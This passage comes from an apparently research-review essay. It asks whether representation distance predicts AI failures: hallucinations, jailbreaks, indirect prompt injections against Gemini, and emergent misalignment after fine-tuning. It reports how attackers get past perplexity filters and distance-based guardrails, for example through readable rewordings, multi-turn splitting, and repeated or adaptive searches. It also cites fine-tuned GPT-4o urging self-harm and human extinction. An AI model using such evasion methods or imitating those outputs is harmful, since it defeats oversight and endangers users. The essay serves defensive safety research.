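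Holding out a fifth of the items for testing did not remove these advantages. Most of the benchmarks paired a true and a false answer to the same question, and the split balanced the two labels but apparently did not keep each pair together. The set of simple facts has 200 true statements based on 78 facts, so the same facts must often have appeared in both training and testing, and a perfect score on that set is little evidence of how well the method works on new facts.

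The choice of layer matters less. Aiersilan reports the AUROC at the best layer for each model and data set, apparently picked using the test scores, but estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower it by at most 0.02.

This experiment doesn't show whether the probes transfer between data sets, because each probe was trained and tested on the same one. Aiersilan names such transfer as an important next step. Probes may have trouble even within one data set. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of associated and unassociated hallucinations, its AUROC was about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for unassociated ones alone.

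In the same experiment, methods that sample several answers and measure their disagreement reached an AUROC of at most 0.541. A score near 0.5 was almost inevitable, because these methods used only the question, and most questions came with both a true and a false answer, which therefore got about the same score. When Cheang and colleagues scored the model's own answers instead, a method of this kind reached 0.84 for Llama's unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for its associated ones.

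### The errors that familiarity hides

How well an alarm works therefore depends on which errors a system makes, and that changes with what people ask about. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their data into three groups by popularity. Llama's answers about the least and most popular groups break down as follows:

| | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
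| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations make up about 1% of the errors about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular. If the answer's probability has the same AUROCs in every group, 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, then averaging them by these shares gives an overall AUROC of about 0.86 for the least popular people and 0.75 for the most popular. A test that asks mostly about obscure people would therefore overstate how well the alarm works for users who ask mostly about famous ones.

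Even for the most popular people, most errors were unassociated, so an unfamiliarity alarm would still be useful. It may become less useful as models learn more, if the gaps in their knowledge shrink faster than the false associations. These experiments can't show whether this will happen, because they cover two small models completing short sentences.

Training a model to refuse questions has the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions when its answer would be an unassociated hallucination. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of questions that led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

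Unfamiliarity can thus predict errors that a model makes because it knows too little about a subject, and perhaps errors about objects it rarely learned to notice. It can't predict errors caused by a strong but misleading association that the model has learned. In those cases the question is familiar, the model is confident, and asking again will often produce the same false answer. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. For Obama's birthplace, a monitor could look up the birth record, which lists Honolulu regardless of how often his name appears near Chicago.

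## Whether jailbreak prompts lie far from ordinary ones

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Such prompts may well lie far from ordinary ones, because developers teach refusal largely with plainly worded harmful requests, and a disguised request may be unlike anything in that training. But many disguises are meant to make a harmful request look harmless, which could place it near ordinary prompts instead.

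### Perplexity and readable text

Some automated attacks produce strings of tokens that make no sense to people. Language models give these strings very low probabilities, so perplexity is an obvious way to detect them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that the inventors of one perplexity filter measured perplexities above 1,000 for nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack.

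In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter of this kind on Google DeepMind's Gemini models. They studied indirect prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model leak private data. On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught between 68% and 90% of unreadable injections while flagging at most 1% of ordinary emails. It worked best when they scored 20 tokens at a time, because averaging over a whole email can hide a short strange passage.

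The filter did little against injections in readable language. On Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary material, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A stricter threshold would cause more false alarms, because code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity.

Pratap and colleagues ran 100 readable jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as forums and code repositories, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They scored each pair of prompt and model at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

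The number of records overstates the evidence because a prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on which model it targets. The filter was effectively tested on only 100 prompts, and it flagged none of them. If these were a random sample of public jailbreaks, the filter could still flag up to about 3% of all public jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues report that the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below that of ordinary prompts. If so, even if every threshold tested was too high, a lower one would mostly flag ordinary prompts.

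A harmful request can also be split into pieces that each look ordinary. The same audit included 6,000 conversations that spread a request over four messages, and a monitor added up the evidence of harm after each message. It raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15% of the others, so it did slightly worse than chance. Four of the six models had refused all 100 single prompts when they had no added defence, but all six were jailbroken in some of these conversations.

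### A guardrail built on Mahalanobis distance

A distance between representations might pick up differences that perplexity misses. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used one in a guardrail, a separate program that screens prompts before they reach the main model. It has five steps:

1. Train GPT-2, a small language model, to label plainly worded prompts as safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe ones. During training, also show it 17,176 jailbreak prompts and push its confidence scores for these away from its scores for the plain prompts.
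2. Represent each prompt by the average of its tokens' representations in the second-to-last layer.
3. Compute the mean of the safe prompts, the mean of the unsafe prompts, and one covariance matrix for both groups.
4. For a new prompt, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each mean and keep the smaller one.
5. Flag the prompt if this distance is larger than 99% of the distances for the plain training prompts.

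Suppose the threshold is 6. The distance check doesn't flag a plain harmful request at distance 9 from the safe mean and 3 from the unsafe mean, because it is a familiar kind that the classifier from step 1 should block. A prompt at distance 9 from the safe mean and 8 from the unsafe mean is unlike either group, so the guardrail flags it and uses it for further training.

Yang and colleagues tested the alarm on 1,050 harmful requests disguised in ten ways and 954 plain prompts. It caught 95.5% of the disguised requests, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were disguised requests, for an F1 of 96.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the plain prompts. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 69%, so the distance separated the two groups.

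It is less clear which features of the prompts the distance responded to. The network had already learned from thousands of jailbreaks, so its representation partly detects known attacks. The plain training prompts were all under 100 characters long, while several of the disguises put the request into code, a cipher or another language. A detector could catch many of these by length or format, and it might also flag harmless prompts that are long or technical. Yang and colleagues also do not report checking whether the disguised requests worked on any model. Their result shows that a distance can be used to detect disguised requests, but not that it can predict which of them would succeed.

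### Where successful jailbreaks sit

Other researchers have studied jailbreaks using the internal representations of the models under attack, and their results differ. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) used the last layer's representation of the final prompt token. They drew a line from the average of 100 plainly harmful prompts to the average of 100 harmless ones, and measured where jailbreaks fell along it. The table gives average distances from the harmless end for three automated attacks. The two ends are 90.5 apart for Llama 2 7B, 75.3 for Llama 3 8B and 79.4 for Gemma 7B.

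| Attack | Llama 2 7B, failed / succeeded | Llama 3 8B, failed / succeeded | Gemma 7B, failed / succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 72.6 / 45.5 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 40.7 / 38.3 |
| AutoDAN | 74.9 / 46.1 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 61.0 / 43.5 |
| PAIR | 37.5 / 28.9 | 29.3 / 27.2 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

Successful jailbreaks were closer to the harmless group than failed ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting those on a larger Llama 2 model. The exception was on Gemma, which barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the successful GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B were only about halfway along the line. On all three models in the table, failed PAIR prompts were closer to the harmless group than successful GCG prompts, so a single cutoff for all three attacks would misclassify many prompts. The failed PAIR prompts may be so close partly because Lin and colleagues counted an unrelated reply as a failed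 attack, so a rewrite that had lost its harmful meaning would lie near the harmless group and still fail.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same Llama 2 7B model. At layer 5, successful jailbreaks lay between the harmful and harmless groups, but by layer 15 they were in the harmful region. Their plots show 150 successful jailbreaks, although the study's two experiments produced only 46.

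Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found no single region for jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B. Seven attack families were spread out, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The plots group prompts by family, not by whether they worked. By contrast, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that in models that read images as well as text, successful jailbreaks formed a region separate from both harmless prompts and refused requests.

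The first two studies both used Llama 2 7B, so the choice of model can't explain why they disagree, but the choice of layer might. The last layer determines the next token, and an answer usually begins with different words than a refusal. By that layer, a successful jailbreak should have moved towards prompts that the model answers, even if a middle layer still represents it as harmful. If so, its closeness to the harmless group at the last layer partly reflects the reply the model is about to give.

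*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) fits this explanation. A probe on the representation just before the reply separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. However, the 300 examples came from only 50 queries, each tried under six conditions, so the probe may partly have learned which queries tend to succeed.

The distance also depends on when it is measured. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured Mahalanobis distances to harmless and harmful instructions after every token. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often overlapped with the harmless group. They drifted into the harmful region as the model wrote its reply, almost at once in Vicuna 7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. A detector that used this drift to trigger a review of the text by a language model stopped 95% of attacks on average.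 This could be useful, but by the time the detector triggers, the model has started to fail, so the distance doesn't show how close the prompt was to causing a failure.

The arrangement of the groups also depended on the reference set. Dang and colleagues repeated their plot with four sets of harmless prompts, and the arrangement differed between them.

Much of this evidence consists of two- or three-dimensional plots, which show little about distances in a space with thousands of dimensions. These plots keep the directions along which the chosen data vary most. Suppose jailbreaks and harmless prompts both have standard deviations of 10 and 5 along two directions. They differ only along a third, where their means are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A two-dimensional plot would drop the third direction and show complete overlap, although that direction separates the groups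 with an AUROC of 0.998.

In the 2024 study, two directions accounted for about half of the variation in Llama 2 7B's representations of harmful and harmless prompts, so a plot of those directions omits the rest. A line between the two groups also can't reveal that jailbreaks differ from both. The study of vision-language models could detect such a difference because it measured cosine distance in the full space, so its evidence is stronger than a plot. Dang and colleagues caution that their plots can't settle whether jailbreaks share a direction in the full space.

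### Scores that respond to the subject

Harmful and harmless test prompts usually differ in subject as well as harmfulness. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They took each token's representation at a layer about two thirds of the way through a network, converted it into a prediction of the next token, and computed the prediction's entropy. For two of the three models, their best score was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma). If the entropies in a Llama prompt are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 bits, they fall on three of four steps and the score is 0.75.

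This score detected harmful prompts very well in two of the models when the harmless prompts came from two general collections. The researchers then replaced these collections with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which touch on sensitive subjects and resemble harmful requests.

| Model | AUROC, general harmless prompts | AUROC, sensitive harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
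| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

In the worst case, Llama's AUROC was 0.09, so the harmless prompt got the more alarming score in 91% of pairs. A score that measured danger would still have rated harmful prompts as more alarming, and one that measured only the subject would have dropped to about 0.5, so the lower values suggest that this score also responds to something else, such as length or phrasing. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to how the prompts are built, and leave a comparison with simple measures of length and topic to future work.

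The study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests, because the harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, nobody checked whether a model would comply with them, and the Llama and Gemma models are base versions without safety training. But the problem it exposes could affect any of these detectors. To show that a score measures danger, researchers need harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in subject, length and format.

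### Distance from the refusal training

If refusal works near its training examples and fails farther away, distance from those examples would be a useful warning. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 5,000 plainly harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 helpful exchanges. The model handled new plain requests well but did poorly on four unfamiliar types of jailbreak. In plots of layer 22, these jailbreaks lay apart from the plain harmful requests and were mixed with harmless instructions. With two other training methods, the jailbreaks lay closer to the plain harmful requests, and the model handled the jailbreaks better.

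Wang and colleagues explain this with a known result from learning theory:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + distance between the two + a constant.

Like the smoothness bound, this is only an upper limit. If the training error is 2%, the distance is 0.5 and the constant is 0.05, the error on new data can be anything up to 57%, so refusal may still work even when the distance is large.

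The outcome also varied from one reply to the next. Sampling 128 replies per prompt and keeping the safest one reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 60%. This is a lenient test, since a model that refuses only 5% of the time would have a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 replies. The prompt's distance from the training data is the same for every reply, so it could at best predict how often refusal fails.

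Screening programs have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard, a widely used classifier of unsafe prompts, 100 harmful requests in plain language and in three disguises. It blocked 72% of the plain versions, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones. The requests were otherwise the same, so the disguises must have caused the drop.

Google DeepMind's results are less clear-cut. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions, using examples with an email tool but none with a calendar tool. They ran three automated searches for injections that would still work, and compared the highest success rates with those for Gemini 2.0, which had not had this training.

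| Search method | Email tool (in training), Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 | Calendar tool (not in training), Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

Against TAP, the training helped much less with the unfamiliar tool. The other two attacks' success rates fell by more percentage points with the unfamiliar tool than with the familiar one. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of this training.

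None of these studies measured each prompt's distance from the refusal examples and checked whether refusal fails more often as that distance grows, and apparently no other published study has either. Lin and colleagues' results come close, because they imply that successful jailbreaks usually lie farther from plainly harmful requests than failed ones do. But these results are group averages, and the harmful requests only stand in for the actual training data.

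Wagle and colleagues compared 30 attacks with harmless counterparts. The overall difference in the model's internal features had a correlation of only 0.21 with the attack's success, which could easily be chance. A measure of how much the attack rerouted influence through the network had a higher correlation, 0.46, but only four of the attacks had succeeded. That measure was zero for all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, so it could not predict anything there. A direct test would also have to compare prompts within one type of attack, since otherwise the distance might only reflect which type a prompt belongs to.

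### When someone selects for failure

Even a strong relation between distance and failure might not hold when an attacker chooses the prompts. Suppose that, of 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, 9,000 lie close to the reference set and 1,000 lie far from it. If 1% of the close prompts and 20% of the distant ones cause a failure, there are 90 failures nearby and 200 far away, so an alarm on distant prompts catches 69% of failures. An attacker who can test prompts will send only the 90 nearby ones that work, and the alarm will catch none of them, even though neither the model nor the distance measure has changed.

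An attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly, without understanding the score. AdaptiveGuard missed 4.5% of the disguised requests. If each attempt has that chance independently, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one past it. If only one in ten of the prompts that get through also works on the main model, the attacker needs about 500 attempts for a 90% chance that at least one does both. In the Gemini experiments, searches often took a few thousand queries, and a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to find.

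Those experiments also show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can mislead. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5, the success rate reached 94.6% in the worst case. The two tests of Gemini 2.5 used different prompts, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but the researchers say the fixed set alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

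Shi and colleagues also repeated the searches with each of eight defences in place on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and search method, attacks developed with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it, and in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence sometimes gave the search poor feedback but was still easy to break, so a failed search is not good evidence of safety.

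The perplexity filter works best on the unreadable text that Beam Search produces, but Beam Search succeeded at most 4.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5, so an attacker would have little reason to use it. The readable jailbreaks in the audit passed the filter even though nobody had tuned them to evade it.

A guarantee such as the smoothness bound would hold against an attacker, because it covers every input. But if a successful jailbreak lies very close to a prompt that the model handles safely, the model's behavior changes sharply over a short distance, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

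The defence that held up best in the Gemini experiments compares the model's intended action with the user's request, rather than measuring how unusual the input is. It never reads the retrieved text, where an attacker could hide instructions. If the user asks for a summary and the model tries to send an email, the defence raises an alarm. It still detected most attacks when the researchers searched for ways around it. It can fail when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, for example when the user wants some emails forwarded and the hidden instructions change the address.

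## Whether distance predicts where fine-tuned misbehaviour spreads

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike a jailbreak, which changes the prompt, it changes the model itself, and sometimes alters its behaviour on subjects far from those in the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

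Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, goes beyond the fine-tuning subject in both prompts and content, and isn't just a loss of ability. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that only gives more bad medical advice doesn't count. The misbehaviour spreads unevenly, so it would be useful to predict which prompts it will affect.

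### Distance from the harmful examples

The strongest evidence that a learned distance can predict a language model's failures comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' messages, and keep the 822 that a small model answers harmfully when told to be evil. This removes prompts that leave no room for a harmful answer.
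2. Before fine-tuning, run the model on these prompts and on the prompts in the harmful data set. Record a middle layer's representation of each prompt's last token.
3. Average the representations from the harmful data set to get its centre, and compute each test prompt's cosine distance from that centre.
4. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data set, have it answer the test prompts, and have another model, GPT-5.4, score each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil).

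The experiments covered 12 combinations of six models and four data sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. The Spearman correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the harmful data tended to get worse answers. The correlation averaged −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the closer prompts were not already getting worse answers.

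### When nearness is the warning sign

This is the reverse of the usual argument for OOD detection. An OOD alarm with the fine-tuning data as its reference set would flag the distant prompts, on which the model behaves best, and accept the near ones. The difference is that this reference set caused the failures. The smoothness condition that limits how often a system can fail near a success also sets a minimum near a failure:

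p(x) ≥ p(x') − L·d(x, x').

If the fine-tuned model fails 90% of the time on a training prompt and L is 2, it fails at least 70% of the time on a prompt at distance 0.1.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified reason why the effect of fine-tuning should fade with distance. A linear layer turns a representation h into hW, so changing the weights by ΔW shifts its output by hΔW. One training step on a prompt with representation h' changes the weights in proportion to h'ᵀg, where g is the direction in which the output should move. The output for another prompt, with representation h, therefore shifts in proportion to (h·h')g. If h' is (1, 0), a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the training prompt's shift, and one at (0, 1) gets none.

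One test of the idea used data that are harmless in their own setting. One data set contains advice to share or retain research data so that others can check the results. Four models gave misaligned answers to between 0.2% and 2.4% of questions about people's privacy before training on this data set, and to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards. In the original models, the representation of a privacy question was about as similar to that of a training prompt as the representations of two training prompts were to each other.

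Bakman and colleagues then reduced this similarity during fine-tuning by subtracting the test questions' average representation from the training prompts' representations. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, which suggests that similarity helps cause the spread. But the models also learned the training data less well, which may explain part of the fall.

### What has to be known beforehand

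The distance predicts where misbehaviour will spread, but not whether it will occur. In the main test, Li and colleagues computed the distance from the training prompts alone, so replacing the bad answers with good ones would not change it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on matched data sets with good answers and found almost no emergent misalignment.

Someone can therefore use the distance only if they already know that the answers are harmful and have access to the model's internal representations. Recognising the harm is harder in the privacy experiment, because all of its training answers were appropriate in their own setting. A reviewer would have to foresee the setting in which they become wrong.

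Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict before training whether a data set would increase a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. A language model read the data and rated how strongly they encouraged each kind. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with past results and reached an AUROC of 0.801 on new models and data sets. The statistical model relied almost entirely on a data set's highest rating for any kind of misbehaviour, rather than its rating for the kind being predicted. A data set's general tendency to encourage misbehaviour can therefore matter more than its closeness to a particular kind in determining whether that kind appears, though distance may still help predict which prompts trigger it.

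### From groups of prompts to single prompts

The −0.73 is a correlation between groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and used each bin's average score. This can raise a correlation a lot. Suppose six prompts at distances 1 to 6 get these scores:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 50 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
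| Average of the pair | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 40 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and score is only −0.2 for the six prompts, but it is −1 for the three pairs.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect in the real data. If scores follow a straight line plus independent noise, bins of 20 turn a correlation of r between single prompts into

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20).

The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, averaged −0.72 between bins. Under these assumptions, that corresponds to about −0.22 between single prompts. If distances and scores are also normally distributed, the closer of two random prompts gets the worse score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the study of macaque neurons, distance predicts results for groups of inputs much better than for a single input.

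Binning also has a legitimate use here, because it averages out random errors in the scores. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.60 with human ones. Averaging can't remove a bias, for example if the judge rated some types of answer as more evil than they are. Better agreement seems possible. GPT-5.4's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.62 with those of two other models, while Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a correlation of 0.87 between two judges on their own data.

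Nobody seems to have repeated the distance test independently. The closest work is *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which predicted scores for single questions from the model's representations before fine-tuning. Its predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation (correlations of about 0.45 to 0.7). But the paper fitted its predictor to observed scores instead of using distance, so representations may hold more information about single prompts than their distance from one centre does.

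### Choices and confounds

Li and colleagues report the layer with the highest correlation for each model, but this is a minor concern because the relation held across many layers. The choice of distance measure can matter more. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave the opposite result, with worse answers farther from the data. The representations pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length, and prompts with longer representations happened to get worse answers.

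A more serious problem is that some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. "What should I do about my boss?" leaves more than a request to translate a sentence. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts that left more room for harm. For three of the four harmful data sets, Li and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts also lay closer to the data, probably because those data sets consist of requests for advice. Distance may therefore partly measure open-endedness.

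The comparison with models before fine-tuning doesn't rule out open-endedness as an explanation, because how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer matters only once a model tends to give one. The least confounded evidence comes from fine-tuning on insecure code, where closer prompts were not clearly more open-ended, but only four of the 12 combinations used insecure code.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is a better check. They made the original models misbehave without fine-tuning, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. They then measured distance from the insecure code as before, using all 2,000 prompts. The table gives the correlations between distance and score, again after binning.

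| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

If the closer prompts simply gave any misbehaving model more opportunity to misbehave, the columns should look alike. They mostly differ, which supports the idea that the training data determine where the misbehaviour spreads. For Olmo, however, distance from the insecure code predicted misbehaviour just as well when the model was only told to be evil, before any training on that code.

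Length could also distort the results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. Replications of the distance result should therefore compare prompts of similar length and open-endedness.

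### The form of the request

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation into a programming task, and insecure code into programming advice. Data in the code format caused less misalignment than data in the advice format, with an average fall of 52.5%. This fits the distance account, because the code-format data lie farther from ordinary chat questions.

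Askin and colleagues separated the effects of subject and task by fine-tuning models on harmful answers in 12 categories, which combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A distance that mainly reflected subject would therefore miss much of this spread.

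Standard tests can miss the problem for the same reason. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Distance from the harmful examples could help testers decide which prompts to try, if they can separate those examples from the harmless ones.

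Misbehaviour can spread through similarity in form as well as in meaning. In some experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an added instruction that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable. Instructions with a similar form later triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite.

A single centre also gives every harmful example equal weight. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each example of bad career advice contributed to a model's misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth of examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a better centre for one model may not suit another.

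### Paraphrases and random tokens

A small change to a prompt can greatly change how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on bad medical advice, with every training prompt ending in an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. When test questions included that instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1% when they didn't. To be useful for predicting where misbehaviour spreads, a distance would have to reflect such small differences between prompts.

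Li and colleagues tested this with eight standard questions. They made 200 versions of each question by adding random tokens to the end, then sampled 30 answers to each version. The meaning stayed largely the same, but average scores for versions of the same question covered a range 52 to 74 points wide, depending on the model. They ran a similar test with 100 paraphrases.

They compared distance with two directions in the representation space. The first, the "misalignment direction", runs from the average representation of a fine-tuned model's aligned answers to that of its misaligned ones. They fitted the second to the scores on the 822 prompts, choosing the weights v so that

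(x − μ)·v

came as close as possible to each score, with a penalty on large weights. Here x is the original model's representation, averaged over its response, and μ is the centre of the harmful data. Suppose μ is (0, 0) and v is (0, 10). The points (5, 0) and (3, 4) are both at Euclidean distance 5 from the centre, but their predicted scores are 0 and 40.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the scores, after binning. The correlation should be strongly negative for a useful distance and strongly positive for a useful direction.

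| Model and change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B (medical), added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (medical), paraphrases | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B (code), added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B (code), paraphrases | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (code), added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
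| Qwen3.5 27B (code), paraphrases | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

When prompts were reworded, distance almost stopped predicting misbehaviour, while the fitted direction still worked moderately well. This is the most important limit on the result, because someone trying to make a model fail can easily reword a prompt. The fitted direction is a probe, and to fit it the researchers had to fine-tune the model and score its answers to hundreds of prompts. It therefore lacks the main advantage of distance, which can be used to predict misbehaviour before fine-tuning.

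### One direction or many

If every harmful data set moved models in the same direction, researchers could fit that direction once and reuse it. Soligo et al., in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that different fine-tuned models converge on one representation of general misalignment. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also found signs of a shared mechanism. They identified the weights that contributed to emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on one subject, then set those weights to zero before fine-tuning a model on a different subject. In most cases this reduced emergent misalignment.

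Li and colleagues found that the agreement between misalignment directions depends on format. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Bakman and colleagues also found that the directions from their three subjects were nearly perpendicular. These findings can be compatible, since models may share some of the weights behind misbehaviour without sharing one direction. But a direction fitted to one harmful data set may be useless for another, or may even increase misbehaviour if engineers use it to correct the model.
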